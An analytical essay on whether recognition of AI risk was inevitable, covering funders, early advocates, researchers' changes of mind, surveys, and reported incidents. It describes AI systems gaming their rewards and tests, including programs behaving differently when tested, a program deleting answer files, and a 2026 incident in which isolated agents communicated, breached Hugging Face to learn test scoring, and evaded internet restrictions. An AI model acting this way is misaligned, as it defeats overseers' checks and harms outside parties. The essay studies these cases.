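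Ahmed and colleagues argue that money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, helped carry these ideas into the mainstream. The events of 2022 offer a rough test of that claim. His fund had announced plans to give away about $160 million across its causes and had paid at least $18.7 million to AI safety when FTX went bankrupt in November. The cause's richest new supporter was disgraced in the same month that ChatGPT was released, yet attention to AI risk then rose faster than ever. This makes it hard to believe that attention simply followed the money from one year to the next, though it doesn't refute the critics, since the earlier grants had already paid for people and organizations, and other donors remained.

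Wealthy companies also don't always want to talk about danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. The same article accuses AI companies of "safety-washing," in which their leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first. Commercial interest can therefore encourage general warnings while suppressing specific ones. Anyone who explains the recognition of AI risk as a result of wealth needs to say which effect was stronger, and when.

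The ideology is also older than the fortunes of rich technologists. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* discusses the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe alongside Wiener's 1960 essay, in which the danger comes from machines that exceed some of their designers' limitations. If the fear has been part of how people think about AI since its early days, rich technologists did not have to invent it and could find it easily.

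### Could other people have taken their places?

Particular people matter more in a small field. Suppose that each suitable person has a 10% chance of filling a given gap within ten years (an invented figure), and that they decide independently. With five such people, the chance that at least one fills the gap is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With fifty, it is over 99%. In a field the size of AI safety in 2005, one person's decision to do something else could easily leave a gap unfilled for a decade. This would rarely happen in a field the size of biology.

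Both assumptions are open to challenge. The number of people who founded institutes or wrote books is a poor guide to how many could have. Once Yudkowsky had an institute, a second person with the same worry had good reason to join or support it instead of starting another, and there would be no record that they might have founded one themselves. The members of the Extropy list were already discussing superintelligence in the 1990s, and they had found one another without being introduced. Their forum gave a potential successor the arguments, an audience and some idea of whom to ask for money.

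These people were probably not independent, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Bostrom's institute, had all belonged to the same forum. Sharing a forum made the movement less vulnerable to the loss of any one person, but if the forum had never existed, or had collapsed in a quarrel in 1995, the main figures and many of their likely replacements might have been lost together.

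Some successors could have come from outside the circle of early advocates. Rees, once a skeptic about the singularity, later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. By January 2015 he was writing that nobody knew where the boundary lay between what might happen with AI and what would remain science fiction. Tegmark came from physics. Both had reputations that the early advocates lacked, and neither needed the job. Their examples show that by 2015 the pool of possible leaders was much larger than the membership of one email list, though they don't prove that the field would have formed without Bostrom, who may have been part of the reason they changed their minds or chose their cause.

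Bostrom's general view of history would imply that he mostly affected when AI risk was recognized. He argues that if scientific and technological work continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that any possible technology could provide. Khatchadourian quotes him comparing this to a traveler whose position after one hour may be very hard to predict, but who will certainly have arrived after five. The conjecture is about inventions, though, and opinions don't accumulate in the same way. People can forget a worry or decide it is embarrassing, as AI researchers had done with Good's.

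The two conferences give some idea of how much individuals could do. In 2009 Horvitz had the authority to assemble leading researchers and present the argument to them, but most left unconvinced. The researchers who met in Puerto Rico six years later were much more receptive.

By the second meeting, Bostrom had made the argument respectable, Musk was offering money, and deep learning had begun to work. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all the contemporaries he spoke to had seen progress they did not expect. Two meetings are too few to separate the effects of these changes. But neither Horvitz's position nor his friendship with Good had been enough in 2009, when skeptics could still point out that the machines did not work very well.

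## Would rising capabilities have forced recognition anyway?

The skeptics' answer of 2009 was going to get weaker as the machines improved, whoever gave the warnings. People who think recognition was inevitable can build on this to describe a mechanism with four steps:

1. AI systems improve in ways that anyone can see.
2. Researchers come to expect human-level AI sooner.
3. Systems misbehave in ways that resemble the predicted dangers.
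4. Developers, the public and governments respond.

None of the steps involves a particular person. They also repeat, because each new generation of systems can surprise researchers and each new incident gives governments another reason to act. As with Bundy's streetcars, missing one opportunity doesn't matter much if another is coming. If each incident had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of setting off a lasting response, regardless of earlier incidents, the chance of a response would be 52% after seven incidents and 88% after twenty.

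This argument for inevitability only works if later incidents stay about as alarming as earlier ones, or become more so. If people get used to incidents, so that the chance of one prompting recognition starts at 10% but halves each time, the total chance never goes above 19%, however many incidents follow.

### Better systems and shorter forecasts

The early advocates contributed little to the first step, at least at the beginning. In 2012 a group at the University of Toronto led by Geoffrey Hinton won the most competitive contest in image recognition by an unprecedented margin. Its program, AlexNet, was a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, but its designers were trying to recognize images rather than prevent a catastrophe.

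That success changed how soon David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, expected human-level AI. He describes the change in *Diary of a Doomer*, a series of posts about twelve years of arguing over AI risk. In 2009, as an undergraduate, he heard a short lecture on neural networks that ended with the conventional wisdom that they "don't work". In late 2012 he watched Hinton's free online course, which included a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but some of its invented words looked plausible. Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and now he thought it might take a couple of decades.

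Krueger (2023) gave a similar account in *Facing AI extinction*, a New Scientist article he wrote well before the series. He said that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. But he was already worried in 2012 that machines would eventually replace people, and he knew that others were making similar arguments in "obscure corners of the internet". The new systems made his existing worry urgent, so in his case the second step affected someone who already knew the idea.

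People who come to expect advanced AI sooner don't always become alarmed. In April 2023 the writer Sarah Constantin published an essay on why she was not an "AI doomer", arguing mainly that machine-learning models were not on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdraws that argument and says she now expects the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She says she still isn't worried on an emotional level, and she sympathizes mostly with AI developers rather than with activists who want regulation. Kurzweil had the same expectations twenty years earlier and was just as calm.

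Progress can even reduce alarm if people expected something more dramatic. In *The AI vibe shift*, Rohit Krishnan recalls a time when people feared that a small improvement might let AI improve itself faster and faster. Two years later, although AI systems had improved a good deal, he found that the public conversation had moved from apocalypse to the everyday difficulty of using AI in companies. People seem to judge a new system partly against the last prediction they heard, so steady progress may reassure someone who expected runaway self-improvement.

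### Going in circles for points

The third step is about failures that look like the predicted dangers. One kind is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples at DeepMind.

The best-known example involves a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers at OpenAI were using reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by rewarding it for good results. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the trained program steered its boat into a lagoon and circled there, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions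 in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. The learning method had worked well, but the researchers had given it the wrong goal.

Engineers had met this kind of failure long before they could have read the early advocates. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, keeping those with the highest average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk, but many were tall and rigid and fell over, which counted as moving fast. In 1997 a student at the University of Texas entered a program in a class tournament for a version of tic-tac-toe on an endless board. It won many games by playing extremely distant moves, because opposing programs ran out of memory trying to store such a large board and crashed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*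 (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from more than 50 researchers, chosen from 90 submissions.

One of these stories closely resembles what the advocates later warned about. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying computer programs that mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the new program's speed in a separate test and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, and to copy quickly everywhere else.

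So engineers discovered the phenomenon independently, more than once, but didn't treat it as a warning. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually saw such results as obstacles, fixed the bug and told the story for laughs at conferences. The third step had been happening since at least 1994, and for about twenty years almost nothing came of it. One obvious reason is that a simulated creature falling over doesn't hurt anyone.

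The same failure can also be received very differently. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode around the goal in circles, collecting reward on every lap. The case became a standard reference that researchers still cite, for example in *ELLA* (2021) and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025).

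A mathematical repair followed within a year. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which behavior is best. Their answer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′ is then:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel out except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this total is the same whatever the program does, so riding in circles gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the task, essentially no other bonus of this kind is safe.

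Two of the three later drew opposite conclusions about AI risk, though they had understood the same failure equally well. Russell became one of the most prominent AI researchers to warn about it, while Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The boat of 2016 went around in circles for much the same reason as the bicycle. But Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's post about it, presented it as a problem for designing safe AI systems and referred readers to a paper on AI safety. They called the boat's behavior "harmless and amusing", so it was no more frightening than the bicycle's. In the eighteen years between the two cases, machines had improved and the advocates' arguments had reached companies like OpenAI. These influences are hard to separate, but the incidents were too similar to explain the difference in how they were presented.

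Without such a frame, engineers can overlook the problem even when the application is dangerous. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars in detail. Eight used extra rewards of this kind, but only two acknowledged it and only one discussed the undesirable consequences. None of the eight discussed guarantees like the one in the 1999 theorem.

### What changed Krueger's colleagues

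Krueger watched similar people respond to the same argument before and after AI systems improved. When he joined a leading deep-learning group in Montreal in 2013, he expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to being replaced by machines, or hadn't really thought about the question. Mostly, they hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and when Krueger said it would "eat the earth", everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

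After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject famous, Krueger started an argument on the group's mailing list that drew 66 replies, including 21 of his own and 11 from Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors. Bengio thought people had read too much science fiction. In one conversation he pointed out that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

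In a later part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger dates the change to about 2020. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could already do much of what modern chatbots do, but getting them to do it took special skill. Getting a model to do what its user wanted was already called alignment, and it had become a practical problem with commercial value. At first, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. Krueger had this conversation half a dozen times at every conference. Within a few years, almost everyone in the field accepted alignment as a core technical problem. Krueger sums up their default attitude as "of course there is an alignment problem, but it's not an existential risk".

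A second change began in 2021 and grew stronger in 2022. Professors who had been in AI as long as he had, or longer, told him they were seriously worried about human extinction and asked what they should do. By his dating, much of this happened before ChatGPT's public release. This supports the mechanism because it suggests that capable systems were already alarming specialists who had no famous product or public statement to follow.

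Krueger's arguments had stayed much the same since 2013 while the systems had changed enormously, so his account is some of the best available evidence that capabilities persuaded people whom arguments had not. But he turns out to be right in his own account, and apart from the old emails he quotes, he relies on memory. The colleagues who approached him were also the worried ones, so his account doesn't show how common the worry was.

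More importantly, they came to Krueger because they remembered what he had said. In his paraphrase, they told him he had been right, which they could only say if they had heard his prediction. Language models may have persuaded them partly because the models fitted an argument they already knew. If so, persuading them took both the argument and the models. The invented model included a case where both were needed, and in it recognition by the end of 2024 was noticeably less likely without the advocates.

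Krueger thinks *Superintelligence* started discussions that otherwise wouldn't have taken place for a long time, because researchers who had been happy to ignore the subject suddenly had to defend themselves in public.

### From alarm to response

Governments responded quickly once AI risk came to their attention in 2023. At a briefing early that year, the White House press secretary laughed when someone asked whether AI might kill everyone on Earth. A few months later, the administration's research plan called for work on existential risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* also reports that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, reposted the one-sentence statement on extinction and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully".

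Sunak was responding to a statement by scientists and company heads as well as to chatbots. Krueger says the statement was his idea, so the fourth step involved someone who had been making the argument for a decade. The speed of the response therefore can't show what governments would have done in response to chatbots alone.

The inevitability argument depends on "warning shots", incidents that reveal a danger without causing the full catastrophe. The early advocates often assumed that there would be none. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, they expected AI to go from seeming fine to being out of control too quickly for a clear public warning. In that case, capabilities would have forced recognition only when it was too late to be useful. The post argues that this assumption looks weaker now that AI has developed more gradually and unevenly than they expected. *Will there be warning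 shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "maybe" and adds that people can use such warnings only if they prepare. It contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 spacecraft, where engineers could find out exactly what had caused a fatal fire and change their methods.

New evidence may also change skeptics' minds very little. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study by Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The evidence that would have divided them most was an evaluation group finding an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. That finding would have raised the skeptics' estimate of a catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. The post raises the question of whether this would be enough to make researchers sound the alarm together. But people can recognize the risk without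 thinking a catastrophe is likely, and a 1% chance of one would justify a great deal of research.

### The incidents of 2026

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of event the third step predicts. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision at every step. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. This resembles the boat in the lagoon, except that an outside company was harmed.

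Developers responded within weeks by pausing some of their training. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, and it said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. AI company employees called for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

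The American government did less. In mid-September President Trump rejected rules for AI, saying that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

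*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how the breach affected an employee of an AI safety organization. The writer had read Yudkowsky in 2022 and put the chance of disaster between 5% and 15%, but admits never really believing it until the breach. Even so, the writer thinks society is "mostly not waking up". One reader replied that a serious warning can make advanced AI look more important and so increase the pressure to build it before China does. Another disagreed, pointing out that only a few companies can do this work and that countries had agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

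The events of 2026 seem to support the idea that rising capabilities force recognition of AI risk, although the people who responded were already familiar with the subject. Systems misbehaved, developers stopped some of their work, and two weeks later a president who opposed guardrails signed an accord.

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano founded. Buck Shlegeris, who once worked at MIRI, co-founded Redwood Research, which also published a report on the breach. Government expertise has similar roots. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. The vocabulary was inherited too. The accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, although its measures come from ordinary company law and accounting. The employee who wrote about the swarm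 recognized the agents' behavior as "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for the drives that Omohundro had described in 2008.

Some of the response would very probably have happened anyway. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and any company would investigate a break-in on that scale. Investigators could also have described it in different terms, such as those of computer security. Schneier, a computer security expert, had signed the statement on extinction, but he used those terms to explain his worry in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023). He argued that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw exposes every system of the same type.

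If everyone had thought in Schneier's terms, the breach might have led to stricter isolation of test systems and perhaps some lawsuits. It is less clear that OpenAI would have paused training, because a company that saw only a security failure could have repaired the isolation and carried on. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that serious incidents provoke a response, but weak evidence that, without earlier advocacy, the response would have been about loss of control.

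### Could developers just patch each failure?

One objection to the mechanism is that engineers can treat every failure as an ordinary defect. Many of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected end this way. In one, researchers used a program called GenProg to repair faulty software and scored each repair by how many tests it passed. When repairing a sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, it produced a program that deleted the files of correct answers, after which every program received a perfect score. The researchers changed the tests or banned certain behavior, and eventually got working software. Ofria also eventually found a repair that worked.

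There is good evidence that patches don't always work this well. If they did, failures could continue for decades without anyone seeing a general problem. In one case, William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their program placed all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists corrected their model, the program found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

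Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to expect more of this. A weak program may miss an intricate loophole in its instructions and do roughly what the designer wanted, while a stronger one may find it. The same instructions can therefore be safe with one system and unsafe with its successor. Asking people to judge the results doesn't fully solve this. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, which made people watching think it had succeeded.

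Skalse, Howe, Krueger and colleagues proved a more general result in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022). They call a measure of success hackable if some change in behavior would raise the measured score while lowering the score the designer cares about. If a system can behave in any way, including at random, every useful measure is hackable unless it ranks all possible behaviors exactly as the true goal does. A trained system won't necessarily find the harmful behavior, though. And when the system has only a finite list of behaviors to choose from, there are always measures that differ from the true goal but aren't hackable. That fits the history fairly well, since patches have worked best on narrow tasks.

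The reply shows that developers will keep needing patches. But this may not alarm them, since software companies have repaired security holes for decades without deciding that software threatens humanity. Whether a failure causes alarm probably depends on whom it harms. Sims could laugh at creatures that fell over, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents and had good reason to complain. As systems do more outside the laboratory, more of their failures will affect people who can't patch the systems and won't want to keep quiet.

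### Did concern about AI speed up AI?

A more serious objection is to the mechanism's first step, that capabilities would have risen at much the same pace without the early advocates. Worry about AI was one of the reasons people founded the companies that advanced those capabilities.

Shane Legg founded DeepMind with two others in 2010. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky had started, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. This shows what he believed a year after founding the company, but it doesn't prove that he founded it because of that belief.

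The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 also mentioned how badly AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly. Altman had a commercial interest in sounding responsible, and he and his colleagues surely had other motives, including ambition and curiosity, but he sent the email privately, before OpenAI existed.

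In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took its aim seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted the work stopped, and Altman may have enjoyed giving him the credit. But if Altman was even half right, AI would have progressed more slowly without the early advocates, and rising capabilities might have taken longer to force recognition of the risk.

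The advocates may even have influenced ChatGPT itself. OpenAI trained it partly with human feedback, rewarding answers that people preferred. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in safety, including Christiano, Legg and Amodei, wrote an important early paper on this method in 2017. Krueger likewise says AI researchers took up alignment because its methods made language models more useful. *What just happened?* argues that alignment research began to change character around the time OpenAI was founded, and that nobody can now define it in a way that makes it reliably good for the world.

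However, much of the progress came from outside DeepMind and OpenAI. A university group built AlexNet. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 while working on translation. Google and Facebook had the money, the data and a commercial reason to continue. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, powerful chatbots would probably still have arrived, but a few years later.

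In the invented model, a five-year delay in capabilities made recognition by the end of 2024 unlikely without the advocates. The objection therefore weakens the claim that capabilities would have forced recognition by 2023 much more than the claim that they would have forced it eventually.

The founders' worries also affected how people heard about the systems. When the head of an AI company says his own product might lead to human extinction, journalists and ministers pay attention in a way they might not for a professor or a blogger. Companies that had never taken the argument for AI risk seriously could have released equally powerful chatbots in 2028 and told everyone the chatbots were safe.

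## What does the arrival of newcomers in 2023 show?

In 2023, researchers and public figures who had not belonged to the early advocates' community joined company heads in warning about AI. The most eminent of these newcomers were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for the neural-network research behind modern AI.

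The newcomers had spent their careers building AI, didn't need the advocates' approval, and became worried after using new systems. This suggests that recognition of AI risk was inevitable, but how strongly depends largely on their prior exposure, meaning any contact they had with the advocates' arguments, direct or through others, before they changed their minds. A researcher who had known an argument for years before believing it may have changed her mind because of the new systems, the argument, or both.

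### Two texts and a resignation

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its reasons included propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilization. Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the first of more than 30,000 people to sign.

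Hinton did not sign, because he still worked at Google and didn't want to criticize AI companies in public until he had left. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported his departure. Hinton said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He had thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or even longer, but he no longer did.

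The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The sentence gave no reasons, so people could sign it for different ones. Schneier, for example, was thinking about computer security.

Both texts came from organizations with close ties to the early advocates or their donors. The Future of Life Institute had hosted the Puerto Rico conference and distributed Musk's money in 2015. When the March letter appeared, the European Union's register of lobbyists listed Musk's foundation as the institute's main funder. The institute's largest gift, however, had come in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, who gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in 2022.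 FTX paid the center another $6.5 million that year, according to lawyers for the bankrupt exchange.

The March letter's first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping control of machines. It also cites a well-known paper on the harms of language models. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote that paper, had studied the same kind of systems but was alarmed by what companies were already doing with AI, and she rejected the letter because she thought it distracted people from that.

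Nobody seems to have published a count of how many prominent signatories had no earlier ties to the advocates. The lists contain little more than names and jobs, so a count would require finding out what each person had read and whom they had met. The result would depend on what counts as a tie. Sam Altman had recommended Bostrom's book in 2015, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had helped organize the Puerto Rico conference, and Amodei had worked on AI safety for years, so none of the three was a newcomer. Hinton and Bengio were newcomers, but both had signed the Future of Life Institute's much milder letter of January 2015, as had LeCun. A count that treated that signature as a tie would exclude the two most famous newcomers of 2023.

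### What changed Bengio's mind?

Bengio gives the fullest account of such a change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted on his website later in 2023. He had done research since 1986 and for most of that time considered it pure science, too far from matching human abilities to be dangerous.

Then he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He says he intellectually understood the argument about losing control but had not "fully digested" what it meant for his own career. He still expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away, and probably so different from existing systems that it would be hard to design safety measures in advance. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own work. He had already encountered the subject several years earlier, when he took part in Krueger's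 mailing-list argument.

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then did better at deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" ability and had spent years trying to give neural networks. He had argued in his papers that existing designs lacked some of the ingredients for it, yet GPT-4's designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. Bengio had been working for more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

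Bengio's case is close to a before-and-after test. He had known Russell's argument for about four years but changed course only when AI systems improved, so the argument alone was not enough. We can't tell whether the improved systems would have been enough without it, because he already knew the argument when he first used them.

Language models seem to have alarmed him in a general way at first, and reading the existing literature then seems to have turned much of that alarm towards control. When he explains why he signed the March letter, he writes mostly about people misusing language models in ways that threaten democracy, public safety and national security. He says that anyone could turn a harmless model into a malicious one with little money or data, and he mentions AutoGPT, a program that showed how easily a chatbot could be turned into an agent acting on the internet. Loss of control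 comes last in his list of ways this could lead to catastrophe. He then read more about AI safety, he writes, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He ends by urging his field to discuss what happens "if we succeed", which is the question from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook.

Bengio is relying on memory, but he wrote within months of the events, and his account doesn't flatter him. He admits "looking the other way" on catastrophic risk and thinks other researchers do the same, because accepting the danger means doubting the value of their own work. If he is right, some of them may have been open to persuasion long before 2023, and ChatGPT made the subject harder to avoid.

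His essay also shows the risk of relying on press reports for people's reasons. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told the BBC or anyone else that.

### What changed for Hinton?

In 2015, the reporter Khatchadourian overheard Hinton talking to Bostrom at a meeting of the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and called himself hopeless about it, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

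Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. A baby can control its mother, he said, but only because biology has wired her to respond.

In interviews after he left Google, Hinton used the same argument, again with the baby as the rare exception. So he had already doubted eight years earlier that people could control superhuman AI, and he mainly changed his mind about when it would arrive. In May 2023 he wrote that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. He was struck that GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He thought this might mean that its way of learning was better than the brain's.

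Part of Hinton's reasoning owed little to the advocates. He had been trying to design computers that would use as little power as the brain, and the work persuaded him that ordinary digital machines have a great advantage over brains. Many copies of the same digital network can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging numbers. People have to explain things to each other, and Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. Although Turing had suggested something like it in 1951 and Bostrom's book lists similar advantages, Hinton reached the idea through his own engineering and might well have done so if nobody had founded an institute in 2000.

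It is less clear that he would then have warned the public. In 2015 he already thought people might be unable to control such machines, yet he kept helping to build them. Expecting them sooner may have been enough to change that. It may also have helped that by 2023 a scientist of his standing could talk about extinction without sounding like a crank.

### A newcomer with different sources

To separate the effect of the machines from the effect of the argument, we would need someone who used the new systems without ever having encountered the argument. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is a little closer to this than Hinton or Bengio. He did not belong to the advocates' community, and he had long doubted that programs like the AI industry's had much to do with real thought.

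In an interview published in the summer of 2023, Hofstadter said recent progress in AI had undermined some of his deepest beliefs. He had thought machines capable of rivaling people were very far away, but now he was afraid they would soon surpass humanity.

But he had known for more than two decades of the idea that machines might replace humanity, partly through people who welcomed it. In 2000 he had organized a symposium at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, with Kurzweil among the speakers. His case suggests that a scientist could become alarmed with little help from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, though it doesn't show that he could have become alarmed without any earlier discussion of superhuman machines.

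By 2023, every famous AI researcher may have already heard the argument for AI risk. *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller, and most people in the field had at least heard colleagues make fun of the idea.

### Why wasn't LeCun persuaded?

LeCun had heard the argument too. In 2019, while he was chief AI scientist at Facebook, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in an article that intelligent machines would have no urge to dominate people. They wrote that humans have this urge because of how they evolved, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

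Russell objected in an online discussion of the article. Like Omohundro, he argued that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself, because even a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that a designer would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people could add terms to the machine's objective if it misbehaved. Bengio joined the discussion and asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point.

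In March 2023 LeCun declined to sign the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. In June he told the BBC that people who feared AI would take over the world were projecting human nature onto machines. He thought language models were a detour on the way to human-level AI, since they learned mostly from text, had little understanding of the physical world and could not really plan. He expected engineers to make more advanced systems safe by improving them gradually, as they had done with jet engines.

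LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about how soon human-level AI would arrive and how hard it would be to control. GPT-4 was evidence about timing, but each man judged it by what he already believed about language models. It was much weaker evidence about control, because a chatbot's ability to write good essays doesn't show whether people will be able to correct a far more capable machine.

His employer may have influenced him. By 2023 the company, now called Meta, was releasing its models for others to build on, and a public panic would have hurt that strategy. But he had defended much the same position for years. Bengio says people on both sides of the debate, including himself, should suspect their own motives.

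The three men had the same specialty, the same award and much the same prior exposure, and they saw the same systems, yet only LeCun did not become alarmed. Better AI systems evidently make an expert more likely to worry, but don't guarantee it. If Hinton had reacted as LeCun did, his name would not have been first on the May statement, and most of the newspaper coverage of it would have begun differently.

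### Did researchers' opinions change?

Three prize-winners are a poor sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the most recent survey, which took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022, so we can compare answers from before and after ChatGPT.

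Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date in the table is the year by which they gave this a 50% chance. The risk figure for 2016 is the median chance they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, for which the question gave extinction as an example. The later figures are for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The last column is the share who thought society should give AI safety research more or much more priority.

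| Survey | Respondents | 50% date | Median risk | More safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

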